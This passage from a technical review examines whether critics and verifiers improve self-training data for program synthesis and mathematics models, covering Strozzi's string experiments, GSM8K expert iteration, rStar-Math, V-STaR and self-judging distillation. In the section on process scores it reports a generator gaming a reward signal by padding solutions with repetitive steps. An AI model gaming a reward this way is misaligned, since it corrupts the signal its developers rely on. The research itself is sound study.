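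where $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores (logits) for starting its answer with "yes" and "no". Since $e^m$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, ranking by the margin is the same as ranking by the odds of "yes". The survivor with the largest margin becomes the system's answer, and only then does the interpreter run it on the hidden examples.

The critic ranks programs for a task without access to that task's hidden examples, so it has to rely on what it learned from other tasks. For instance, a program that copies characters from fixed positions may fit two names of similar length but fail on a longer one, and a critic could learn to score such programs lower.

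Because the critic and the generator share an underlying model, the critic may miss mistakes that the generator also fails to recognise, or it may be unusually good at spotting them. Strozzi acknowledges that using a critic based on a separate model would make the test cleaner.

### How the number of visible examples changes the critic's room

Before training a critic, Strozzi varied the number of visible examples and measured how often the survivors were divergent. The last column below is the selection ceiling minus the unranked result, which is the most any ranking could have added.

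| Visible examples | Most probable program correct | Unranked survivor correct | Selection ceiling | Divergent tasks | Room for a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 17.5% | 31.0% | 22.5% | 13.5 |
| 2 | 25.5% | 31.5% | 46.0% | 26.5% | 14.5 |
| 3 | 28.5% | 35.0% | 46.0% | 17.5% | 11.0 |
| 5 | 34.5% | 49.5% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 3.0 |

With one example, the generator has little information about the task, and on most tasks none of its eight programs is correct, so ranking them can't help. More examples give the generator more information and let the interpreter reject more wrong programs. With five examples, most tasks that have a correct surviving program have no wrong survivors that could be ranked above it.

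Strozzi chose two visible examples for the later experiments because divergence was highest there. The 9.1-point gain therefore comes from the setting most favourable to a critic. With five visible examples, even a perfect critic would have gained only 3 points.

The sweep used one division of the examples and one set of samples per setting, so small differences between settings mean little. Three runs of the two-example setting on the same division gave 53, 47 and 45 divergent tasks, a spread as large as the difference between one visible example and two. The drop to 21 tasks at five examples is much too large for this variation to explain.

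Where more test cases are available, adding them can help more than any critic. In the table, an unranked pick with five visible examples solved 49.5% of tasks, while a perfect selector with two would have solved only 46%. This is partly because the generator also sees the added examples in this experiment.

### The critic's gain on divergent tasks

For the main comparison, Strozzi divided the twelve examples into visible and hidden in six different ways. The critic solved more tasks in all six, by 13 to 25 out of 200, an average of 9.1 percentage points. On divergent tasks, its pick was correct 92.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for an unranked pick. The critic's rate also varied much less across the six divisions, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for the unranked pick.

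Both rules chose from the same candidates in each run. This matters because sampling alone changes the totals. On one division, the unranked rule solved 63, 67 and 71 tasks in the same three runs. Comparing the critic in one run with the unranked rule in another could have produced an error of several points in either direction.

The counts for that division, which Strozzi labels seed 1234, show where the gain came from. The published totals determine the number of tasks in each row.

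| Survivors on the task | Tasks | Unranked pick correct | Critic's pick correct | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Divergent | 45 | 24 | 42 | 45 |
| None correct, or no survivors | 112 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 67 | 85 | 88 |

All 18 of the critic's extra tasks were divergent, as were all 13 on a second division. The identity derived earlier guarantees this for any critic, good or poor. The informative number is the critic's success on 42 of the 45 divergent tasks. No ranking could have improved on the unranked pick by more than 21 tasks, and the critic improved on it by 18.

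Theory gave no reason to expect a hit rate above 90%, so it is encouraging that a model of this size reached it from two examples and the text of a program. But the test was favorable to the critic because the same random procedure produces all the tasks, so the critic could learn what programs and inputs in this domain usually look like. Tasks from real spreadsheet users don't come from a single procedure. The six divisions also share one trained generator and one trained critic, so the small spread between them doesn't show how much the result would change if Strozzi trained the critic again.

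Averaged over the six divisions, the first generator's single most probable program was right on 24.4% of tasks. Sampling eight programs, discarding those that failed a visible example and taking an unranked survivor raised this to 34.1%. The interpreter and the extra samples together contributed about as much as the critic did afterwards. At least one program fitted the visible examples on 59.4% of tasks, but a correct one was present on only 46.7%, so on 12.7% of tasks every survivor was wrong.

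### Training the generator on its own programs

In the second part of the study, Strozzi left out the critic and retrained the generator on its own programs. In each round, the current generator attempted new tasks, the interpreter tested its programs on the visible and hidden examples, and the next generator trained on the programs that passed. The random program used to create a task never entered the training data. Each round used only newly generated data so that any damage from self-training would show up quickly.

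The hidden examples are available for training because Strozzi made the tasks and knows the answers. A developer in this position can check programs on new inputs by running them in the interpreter, and so has no reason to use a critic to predict which ones work. The critic would be useful for training on tasks that come with only two examples, such as requests collected from users.

The first generator's averages give a rough estimate of the share of training programs that would be correct if the developer kept one survivor for each task that had any. The share would be about 57% without ranking (34.1/59.4), about 73% with the critic's average gain added, and about 79% with perfect ranking. The errors left after perfect ranking would come from tasks with no correct survivor. An experiment is still needed to test whether a generator trained on the 73% set would outperform one trained on the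 57% set or on all the survivors.

Self-training on fully checked programs did help. Strozzi ran the whole procedure four times with different training seeds and measured pass@8, the ceiling for eight candidates. On the easy bank, pass@8 rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the hard bank, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. The second-round gain on the easy bank is uncertain, since it varied by 2.8 points between runs and was negative in one.

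The slowdown matters to Strozzi's main question of whether self-training compounds. If it does, each round should make the next more productive, or the model should learn to solve tasks beyond the original generator's reach. The alternative, which Strozzi calls amplification, is that training makes the generator more likely to write programs it could already find with enough attempts. On this definition, shrinking gains count as evidence for amplification.

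Two rounds are too few to describe a trend with much confidence. In the original run, the hard bank's ceiling rose by 3.2 points in the first round and 3.9 in the second, averaged over the six divisions, which looks like slight acceleration. Strozzi attributes this to chance in that run, because the average gain over the four runs was smaller in the second round than in the first. That is reasonable, but the hard bank was still improving when the experiment stopped, and further rounds might have shown a different trend.

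The generator's first attempt improved more than the ceiling. On the easy bank in the original run, the generator's most probable program was correct for 51 tasks at the start and 76 after two rounds, while the ceiling rose from 92 to 106. Divergence fell as the generator improved. The training data became more varied, with the number of distinct correct programs per solved task increasing from 2.79 to 4.05.

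Strozzi also asked whether self-training helps most where the generator is weakest. Raw gains can mislead here, because a group of tasks that starts at 20% has more room to improve than one that starts at 80%. The study therefore divides the gain by the room available,

$$\frac{\text{new rate} - \text{old rate}}{1 - \text{old rate}}.$$

In the first round, the weakest group of easy-bank tasks closed 11.1% of its gap, compared with 7.4% for a stronger group and 5.3% for a control group that also started low. In the second round, a single task accounted for the weak group's advantage on the easy bank, and the weak group improved least on the hard bank. These results come from one division of the tasks and one training run, and they give little support for a lasting effect.

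### The crossover between eight and sixty-four attempts

People often argue that a model has gained a new capability if, after training, it can solve a class of problems that it could not solve before. Strozzi found that this test fails here. The first generator had trained only on programs of up to three atoms, but it already solved between a quarter and a half of the tasks in some four-atom classes. The classes that rose from zero during self-training contained at most five tasks each. A generator that can solve 20% of a class of tasks will still fail all five tasks in a random sample about a third of the time.

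The better test gives the original generator many more attempts. Strozzi compared the original generator, fine-tuned on synthetic tasks but not yet self-trained, with the second-round generator at 8 and 64 samples per task.

| Task bank | Generator | pass@8 | pass@64 | Gain from more samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Original | 46.0% | 68.0% | 22.0 points |
| Easy | After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 points |
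| Hard | Original | 38.0% | 57.5% | 19.5 points |
| Hard | After two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% | 6.5 points |

The retrained generator is ahead with eight attempts and behind with 64. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a generator has a 5% chance of solving each of two tasks on any one attempt. On average, it will solve 34% of them with eight attempts and 96% with 64. If training raises the chance to 30% on one task and lowers it to 0.1% on the other, the averages become 48% and 53%. The trained generator does better with eight attempts because it almost always solves the first task, but worse with 64 because it still rarely solves the second.

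Strozzi interprets the crossover in the same way, as probability concentrating on fewer solutions. This could happen while the training programs became more varied because variety was measured by counting the distinct correct programs collected for tasks the generator solved, whereas the crossover concerns how many tasks it can solve at all.

All four retrained generators solved fewer tasks than the original at 64 samples on both banks, by 6 to 13 tasks on the easy bank and 7 to 15 on the hard one. These comparisons are not fully independent, because all four use the same single measurement of the original generator on each bank. If that measurement was high by chance, all four gaps would look too large. Strozzi estimates the noise from dividing the examples at about 2 points, and the smallest gap on the easy bank is 3 points. The crossover is probably real, because the larger gaps reach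 6 or 7 points, but its size is uncertain until someone repeats the measurement at 64 samples.

In a later study, *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe their experiments on competition mathematics with the larger Qwen3-8B as a replication of Strozzi's result in another domain. Unlike the string experiment, they also trained a copy of the model on a stronger teacher's solutions for comparison. Of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, training on the teacher's solutions produced a detectable improvement on 8 to 11, depending on the training run, while self-training did so on 0 to 2. The teacher result shows that the test could detect progress on rarely solved problems.

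Xu and colleagues also measured how often such progress appears by chance. They ran two rounds of sampling on an untrained model, with 128 samples per problem in each. In the second round, the model solved 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first, each in only one of the 128 samples. Lists of newly solved tasks are therefore unreliable unless the untrained model is also measured twice. The problem is less serious for Strozzi's crossover, which compares totals, because tasks gained by luck tend to offset tasks lost by luck.

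Strozzi cautions that the conclusion may not extend to self-training with a different source of feedback. The training procedure reinforces only programs that the generator has already written and the interpreter has confirmed, and it does not reward exploring unusual ones.

### Tasks where only wrong programs fit

At 64 samples, the original generator found a program that fit both visible examples on 79.0% of easy tasks, but a correct program on only 68.0%. On hard tasks, the figures were 68.5% and 57.5%. The 11-point difference on each bank represents 22 tasks where the generator wrote at least one program that fit the visible examples, but all such programs were wrong.

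Drawing more samples did little to shrink this group, which made up 12.7% of the easy bank on average with eight samples and only slightly less with 64. Extra samples can find a correct program for a task that had only wrong survivors, but they can also produce a wrong first survivor for a task that had none. Self-training also had a limited effect. The average changes Strozzi reports imply that the group's share with eight samples fell to about 10% after the first round and stayed there after the second.

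Strozzi treats the 11-point band as a hard limit on what selection or self-training can achieve with this model. It does limit selection from those 64 samples, because none of them contains a correct program for these tasks. The evidence doesn't show that it limits self-training, because the model might solve some of these tasks on the hundredth or thousandth attempt, and training on other tasks might make a correct program more likely.

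In a training set built from the two-example check alone, these tasks would introduce errors that ranking can't remove. The keep-all rule would include all of their wrong programs, and the critic-pick rule would include one per task. A critic could help only if the developer also set a minimum score and dropped any task whose best survivor scored below it.

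## Training experiments in mathematics with known answers

In Strozzi's experiment, the critic never chose training data. Several teams working on mathematics have tested critics in that role by training one copy of a model on solutions that a critic picked and another on solutions that only had to pass an answer check. The check's false positives are solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

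Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model trained on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. The final answer, 12, is correct, so a rule that keeps every solution with a correct answer would train the generator to write more solutions like this one.

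A critic that removed such solutions might make the trained model's reasoning sounder or its final answers on new problems more accurate. One can improve without the other, and most of the experiments measure only final answers.

### How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning

A critic can help more when more of the solutions that pass the verifier contain flawed reasoning. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, sampled about 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and used the language model Claude to look for errors. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the solutions with right answers. One training problem is to find a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams in as few weighings as possible. The model's solution begins by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest, which would not balance even if every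 coin were genuine. It still ends with the right answer, 2, which is easy to get by luck.

Uesato and colleagues had people check the steps in solutions to GSM8K's simpler problems. For three models that answered by majority vote over 96 samples, annotators found at least one wrong step in 11% to 20% of the solutions with correct answers. These figures are averages over annotators who often disagreed. The highest, 19.8%, would be 7.9% if it counted only solutions that both annotators faulted, and 31.7% if it counted solutions that either faulted. Claude's 26.3% may depend just as heavily on how strict the judge is.

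Stronger models make these errors too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 questions on which a baseline model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but always through flawed reasoning. On these questions, GPT-5-thinking's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini-2.5-Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. The rates on ordinary problems are probably much lower, because the researchers chose questions likely to produce this kind of error. All the baseline model's solutions that pass the answer check on these questions are false positives, so only a minimum score could keep them out of the training data.

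The answer key can also be wrong. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, checked 20 problems that their system had failed to solve after many attempts and found that 19 had a wrong recorded answer. The error rate must be far lower across their full set of 747,000 problems, because correct solutions to problems with wrong recorded answers count as failures, so these problems are overrepresented among the unsolved ones. When the recorded answer is wrong, any solution that passes the check is a false positive, and a critic that ranks only passing solutions cannot recover the correct ones that the check rejected.

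### Expert iteration on GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues made the first direct comparison of the two methods in 2022, with a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained on 7,118 GSM8K problems and tested on 1,319. They ran the self-training loop for five rounds and reported whichever of the five generators had the lowest error on the test problems, which makes all the results look slightly better than they should.

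The experiment had two starting points. The few-shot generator was the pretrained model with five worked examples in its prompt. The supervised generator had already been trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions.

With answer-check selection, the generator wrote 96 solutions per problem. The few-shot runs kept every solution with the right answer, and the supervised runs kept one correct solution at random. With outcome-model selection, both kinds of run kept the solution that the outcome reward model scored highest out of 96. Another supervised run used a process reward model to build each solution. The generator repeatedly proposed 96 next steps, and the process model picked one each time, until the solution reached a final answer or 15 steps.

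The table gives results on the test problems. "Greedy" means the generator produced one solution per problem by greedy decoding. "Reranked" means it produced 96 solutions per problem and a reward model helped choose among them. "Reasoning errors" means the share of solutions with right answers that had at least one wrong step, as judged by people on 200 problems per model.

| Start | What chose the training solutions | Answer errors, greedy | Answer errors, reranked | Reasoning errors, reranked |
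|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Answer check, keeping all | 36.4% | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Few-shot | Outcome model, keeping one | 31.5% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Supervised | Answer check, keeping one at random | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Supervised | Outcome model, keeping one | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Supervised | Process model, step by step | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The greedy results best reflect what the generator learned, because they involve no critic at test time. Outcome-model selection reduced greedy answer errors by 4.9 points with the few-shot start and 3.8 points with the supervised start. With reranking, the gains shrank to 2.8 and 1.5 points, presumably because the critic choosing the final answer makes up for some of the difference in training. The 1.5-point gain amounts to about 20 test problems and could be due to chance.

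The fall in reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5% depends on how the annotators' disagreements are counted. If one annotator's objection is enough to count an error, the rates are 22.8% for answer-check selection and 8.4% for outcome-model selection. If both annotators have to object, the rates are 2.1% and 2.6%, so the advantage disappears. The improvement is therefore in solutions the annotators disagreed about, which may have been unclear rather than plainly wrong. With the supervised starting point, the difference is 0.3 points, or less than one solution in 200.

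The few-shot runs also differ in how much data they kept. A single sample from the few-shot generator was correct about 22% of the time on the test problems. At that rate, the answer check would have kept about 150,000 solutions in the first round, many for easy problems, while the outcome model kept 7,118. The supervised runs avoid this confound because both rules keep one solution per problem, and the gain with greedy decoding was still 3.8 points.

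Both rules chose from 96 samples, and the outcome model was trained on the same answer key that the check used, so neither extra samples nor a stronger labeller explains that gain. The outcome model's choice did not have to pass the answer check, so the experiment compares a critic with a verifier and doesn't measure what a critic adds once the verifier has removed the wrong answers.

The outcome model selected better training data than the answer check whose verdicts it was trained to predict. A possible explanation is that it agreed more with human step labels (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to problems like GSM8K's, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right number. Where wrong steps often lead to the right answer, the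 same labels would teach a critic less about reasoning.

Human labels gave the process model no clear advantage over the outcome model. With greedy decoding, the answer error rate was 3.2 points higher when the process model selected the training data. This is an imperfect test of the labels, however, because the process model had step labels for only 1,560 solutions and selected individual steps instead of complete solutions. The training method also made no visible difference on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, where every model got 60% to 70% of the problems wrong.

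### Ranking solutions that have passed the answer check

Guan and colleagues ran a comparison that comes closer to isolating the critic's effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two solutions per problem that reached the right answer, all from the same generator. They chose the two at random for one training set. For another, they sampled 32 solutions per problem and ranked them with an outcome model. A further training set came from tree search, which involves more than ranking. The table gives the percentage of problems that each resulting model solved.

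| Benchmark | Random | Ranked by outcome model | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Olympiad Bench | 41.0 | 44.7 | 47.1 |
| College Math | 48.0 | 50.8 | 52.5 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 65.7 |

The model trained on ranked solutions did better on all seven benchmarks, by 2.8 points on average. The gains on AIME and AMC are only one problem each, so they mean little alone, but noise in the test problems is unlikely to favour the same model seven times. Chance differences between the two training runs could explain the consistent gains, since they affect every benchmark at once. The number of samples could also explain them. If the random set came from fewer than 32 attempts per problem, it would have contained fewer hard problems, which take many attempts to answer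 correctly.

Ye and colleagues compared using a critic with keeping every solution that reaches the right answer. They used RAFT++, a form of repeated rejection sampling that trains only on such solutions. Keeping all of them gave an average benchmark score of 35.27 with four samples per problem and 37.75 with eight. The score rose to 39.29 when a process reward model ranked the eight samples and training used at most four.

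The critic therefore added about 1.5 points over keeping everything from the same number of samples, even though it left less data to train on. Doubling the samples without a critic had added 2.5 points. The ranked run also had a lower limit on solutions per problem, which reduces the weight of easy problems. A run that kept random correct answers under the same limit would separate this effect from that of the ranking.

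The critic here was a ready-made process model with 7 billion parameters, so it brought in information from its own training labels. The gain may therefore have come from a stronger labeller. The team's reinforcement-learning experiments provide evidence against this. When they replaced the critic with one of 1.5 billion parameters, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter generator fell only from 51.7 to between 50.5 and 51.0, still slightly above the 49.9 it reached with no critic.

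Those experiments used GRPO, a method that makes right-answer solutions more probable and wrong-answer solutions less probable. The team generated more solutions than they needed and used the process model to choose which right-answer solutions to train on, while keeping the numbers of right and wrong solutions as close to equal as possible. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised the average score from 37.2 to 40.2 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 49.9 to 50.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one, and from 23.6 to 25.4 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Ye and colleagues also report that their method outperformed ordinary GRPO at equal estimated compute.

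Removing solutions at random was only slightly better than ordinary GRPO. Most of the gain therefore came from the process scores, and using them on right-answer solutions helped more than using them on wrong ones. For the Llama model, also filtering the wrong solutions by score reduced the average to 22.7, below the result with no critic. The gain was largest on problems that the original model had never solved. This fits the earlier prediction that false positives make up a larger share of surviving solutions on hard prompts, although the team attributes it to hard problems needing longer reasoning, with more places to go wrong.

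The filter achieved these gains without being very precise. Among solutions with correct answers, dropping the lower-scoring half removed 65.9% of those that Claude considered flawed, whereas dropping a random half would have removed 50%. Flawed solutions therefore fell from 26% of the set to about 18%. The filter also removed about 44% of the sound solutions. A better critic could remove more of the flawed solutions and keep more of the sound ones.

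The critic had little effect on the trained model's reasoning. On test problems, Claude found flaws in 8% of the right-answer solutions from the model trained with ordinary GRPO and 6% of those from the model trained with the critic, both far below the 26% found before training. The audits before and after training covered different solutions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but rewarding final answers alone seems to have removed most of the flawed reasoning in this setting.

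### When tree search produces the solutions

In the table from Guan and colleagues, the tree-search model beat the model trained on ranked solutions by 5 points on MATH and by four problems out of 30 on AIME. Several other things changed along with the process critic, so the critic may not account for all of the improvement.

Tree search builds a solution one step at a time and returns more often to the partial solutions that look most promising. In *rStar-Math*, the generator writes each step with a piece of Python code, and the system discards the step if the code fails to run. When a path reaches a final answer, every step on it gains 1 if the answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, so steps that often lead to right answers accumulate high values over many attempts. From the third round of training, a process model supplies a starting value for each step to guide the search. Among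 the solutions that reach the right answer, the two with the highest average step values enter the training set.

When 16 attempts failed to solve a problem, the search made up to 128 more and also started new trees. Between the third and fourth rounds, the share of Olympiad-level problems with at least one right-answer solution rose from 62% to 81%. The model in the table was trained on data from this fourth round. Its lead over the model trained on the ranked set could come from better solutions, more hard problems or both, and the ablation can't show which. A stronger labeller is a less likely explanation because, although the project started from the solutions of a 236-billion-parameter model, the random, ranked and tree-search sets all came from the same later generator.

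Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, compared process-guided tree search with the method of Singh and colleagues, which samples complete solutions and keeps the ones with right answers. Their critic predicts a value between 0 and 1 for each partial solution. The value after step $k$ is

$$v_k = \max(v_{k-1} + w_k,\, 0), \qquad w_k = \frac{1-v_{k-1}}{m_k+1}(1-2r_k),$$

where $m_k$ is the number of steps still needed and $r_k$ is 0 for a good step and 1 for a bad one. For a solution with four good steps, the value rises from 0 to 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and finally 1, so it measures progress towards the answer. During self-training, a step counts as good if the search reached a right answer from it. As in *Math-Shepherd*, the label therefore measures a step's potential rather than its correctness.

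The team trained three models for two rounds with each method. The results on MATH, in percentages of problems solved, were mixed.

| Model | Before training | Answer check, round 1 | Tree search, round 1 | Answer check, round 2 | Tree search, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 20.8 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B: MetaMATH | 29.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.2 | 22.7 | 24.9 | 25.9 | 23.9 |

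After two rounds, tree search was ahead by 0.8 and 0.5 points on two models and behind by 2 points on the third. Both methods left the Mistral model worse than before training. LLaMA may have learned little new mathematics in the first round despite its large improvement, because the untrained model already scored 30.0% when its prompt included a few worked examples.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the average over MATH and two other tests, on which tree search led by 2.2 to 2.6 points after two rounds. A baseline in which the model judged its own solutions without an answer key scored in between. Much of tree search's lead comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing scores about 25% and most of the models scored within a few points of that. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the critic for mathematics.

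The small reported advantages may have other causes. Search replaced independent sampling when the process model was added. The process model's initial training data also included 11,554 science questions with correct step-by-step solutions, which the answer check did not use.

### Experiments in which selection did not help

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a critic alongside the generator but did not use it to choose the generator's training data. Over three rounds, the generator wrote 16 solutions per problem and trained on all the correct ones, while the critic trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. At test time, the critic ranked many candidate solutions to choose an answer, which raised accuracy in mathematics by 6 to 17 points over earlier self-training and critic methods.

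The team then tested the critic inside the training loop. In each round, they sampled 64 solutions per problem, four times as many as the standard method, and trained the generator on the eight correct solutions that the critic scored highest. After three rounds, the generator solved 46.3% of problems with one attempt, and 53.2% when the critic chose among 64 attempts. They concluded that selecting training data with the critic gave no substantial gain, even with the extra samples.

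Hosseini and colleagues ran this test only on MBPP, a set of short programming problems where unit tests serve as the verifier, so the result isn't direct evidence about flawed reasoning in mathematics. The filter also kept every correct solution to any problem that had eight or fewer, so the critic could remove solutions only from problems that the generator solved more often. False positives tend to be rarer there, which limited how much the critic could help. Keeping only the top one or two solutions per problem would have been a stronger test. They leave open whether other tasks or ways of sampling would give a different result.

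The null result in mathematics comes from the OpenThoughts project's report, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (2025). Guha, Marten and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, write 63,200 answers to mathematics questions. They tested each filter separately by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 answers sampled from those that passed it. For the control, they chose 31,600 answers at random.

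| Filter on DeepSeek-R1's answers | Mathematics average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None, training on all 63,200 | 65.6 | 0.9 |
| Random half | 64.8 | 0.9 |
| No very long paragraphs | 64.5 | 0.9 |
| Shortest answers to each question | 63.7 | 1.1 |
| English only | 63.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer correct | 61.4 | 1.1 |

No filter, including majority vote, beat random selection. Most of the differences are small enough to be noise, but the model trained on answers that passed a GPT-4o-mini check scored 3.4 points lower than the random control, more than twice the standard error of the difference. Guha and colleagues dropped answer filtering from their final recipe and improved the data in other ways. Changing the teacher from DeepSeek-R1 to QwQ-32B raised the mathematics average by 6.8 points, and choosing questions that were harder or needed longer responses also helped.

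This is a good reason to doubt that a quality filter improves training data just because it seems plausible. It is weaker evidence about self-training, for two reasons. The answers came from a teacher much stronger than the student, so even a flawed answer could contain reasoning that was new to the student. And GPT-4o-mini had to judge the work of a model much better at mathematics without an answer key, so it may have rejected correct answers to hard questions because it couldn't follow them. Guan and colleagues and Ye and colleagues found gains from ranking solutions that had already passed a check against known answers, which none of the filters in this comparison did.

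### Where process scores go wrong

A process model that works well as a filter can fail as a reward. Ye and colleagues also tried adding the average step score to the answer reward, a common way of combining the two. The generator learned to raise its average by writing long solutions full of repetitive steps, and its outputs became much less varied. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary GRPO for all three models, at 35.3 versus 37.2, 47.3 versus 49.9 and, for the Llama model, 15.7 versus 23.6. The Llama result may be especially poor because the critic was trained on solutions from a different model, Qwen.

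Filtering limits this damage because a high process score only helps a solution stay in the training set. It can't make a wrong answer count as right, and the training update doesn't depend on how high the score is. Over many rounds, however, filtering still favours whatever the critic overrates. Ye and colleagues also warn that their filter may remove valid but unusual solutions.

Averaging over steps can also give a high score to a solution with nine sound steps and one fatal mistake, and many wrong solutions are like this. When the team ranked right and wrong solutions together instead of separately, they got the worst results of any filter they tried. The score can also depend on how a program divides a solution into steps. Their filter starts a new step at every line break and penalises solutions that have only one step or too many.

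*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a positive bonus for the steps of a wrong solution can distort training even when the process model is good. It proposes subtracting the average process score of the wrong solutions to each problem, so that the scores indicate only which wrong solutions are better than others. Fine-tuning only on solutions with right answers avoids this particular problem, because the wrong ones never enter the training set.

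Ranking one acceptable solution above another remains difficult. Guan and colleagues observe that even experts struggle to say consistently which of several correct steps is best, and that the values from their tree search are too noisy to use as exact scores. They therefore trained their process model only to prefer high-value steps on paths to right answers over low-value steps on paths to wrong ones. Test-time search with this model solved 89.4% of MATH problems, compared with 88.2% for a model trained to predict the values directly. Like the outcome labels described earlier, these training pairs don't directly compare a sound solution with a flawed one that reached the same answer.

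## Training experiments without an answer key

Most of the critics in the mathematics experiments depended on an answer key, either to remove wrong solutions or to label the critics' training data. Many tasks have no answer key or other automatic check. For these tasks, a developer can ask a model to judge the candidates. The judge is often the generator itself with a different prompt.

Without a verifier, the keep-all rule means training on every output, right or wrong. A judge is worth using only if the outputs it accepts train a better model than the whole unfiltered set does. There are plenty of errors for the judge to remove, but training on unfiltered outputs sometimes improves a model too, so this baseline can be surprisingly strong.

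### A model that judges its own solutions

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang took 53,125 mathematics, 26,041 science and 9,168 programming questions from the OpenThoughts project and ignored the answers that came with them. Qwen3-4B wrote n candidate solutions to each question and then judged them itself in three stages, without running any of the code.

The first stage tests whether a solution addresses the right question. The model guesses the question from the solution alone, then compares its guess with the real one. Next, the model checks for factual errors, miscalculations and faulty logic, and is instructed to lean towards accepting when unsure. In the final, stricter stage, the model must work out its own reference solution and accept only a complete answer that is at least 95% correct. The model repeats each stage v times, and a solution passes only if every verdict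 is "yes".

With v = 5, a solution needs 15 favourable verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, a solution with a 99% chance of a "yes" each time would pass 86% of the time, compared with 46% for a 95% chance and less than 4% for an 80% chance. Requiring unanimity can therefore remove solutions that the model sometimes rejects, but no value of v will remove a mistake that the model never detects.

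The table gives the change in Qwen3-4B's accuracy after training, in percentage points, averaged over two held-out tests in each subject. The judged runs trained on the first accepted solution to each question.

| Selection | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| n = 1, v = 1 | +3.2 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| n = 1, v = 3 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
| n = 1, v = 5 | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
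| n = 4, v = 1 | +3.2 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| n = 4, v = 3 | +4.4 | +6.6 | +1.0 |
| n = 4, v = 5 | +3.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| n = 8, v = 1 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| n = 8, v = 3 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| n = 8, v = 5 | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

The judge made the clearest difference in programming, where training without filtering hurt performance and eight of the nine settings that used the judge improved it. One candidate per question with v = 3 did almost as well as eight candidates with v = 5, with at most 12 judging calls per question instead of 160.

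The 8.4-point gain in mathematics is an outlier. The other eight judged settings gained between 1.5 and 4.4 points, and unfiltered training gained 2.4. With eight candidates, raising v from 3 to 5 added 8.3 points on the AIME 2026 contest but only 0.3 on the HMMT contest. On the four mathematics tests that Lee and Liang used for validation, the best setting gained 5.0 points on average and unfiltered training gained 3.8. They trained only once per setting, so chance may account for much of the 8.4-point gain.

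Averaging all nine settings gives a steadier estimate of the judge's gain over unfiltered training, which is about 1.6 points in mathematics, 0.4 in science and 3.9 in programming. These averages probably understate what a well-tuned judge adds, because they include the weaker settings. The headline figures in the abstract overstate it. The 16.7 points given for mathematics is the sum of the gains on the two contests.

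The design of the judge may matter too. With n = 8 and v = 5, a simple prompt asking whether the solution was accurate and correct led to a gain of 4.9 points in mathematics, compared with 8.4 for the three-stage judge. But a solution needed only five favourable verdicts to pass the simple judge and 15 to pass the three-stage judge, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of asking different questions from that of asking more often.

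The best recipe also raised the scores of the 0.6-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 by 2.1 to 5.0 points, depending on the subject. Some of this gain may not come from judging, because Lee and Liang removed malformed outputs, such as unfinished reasoning, before judging, and a model can score higher just by learning to finish its answers. They ran the unfiltered comparison only on the 4-billion-parameter model.

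The judge was also used at test time to pick among eight candidate answers to each contest problem, which took up to 168 model calls per problem. This raised the untrained Qwen3-4B to 68.0% on AIME 2026 and 45.3% on HMMT. The trained model reached 69.3% and 46.0% with one call per problem, so training had apparently built the benefit of the judging into the model's parameters.

### Keeping the first accepted solution or all of them

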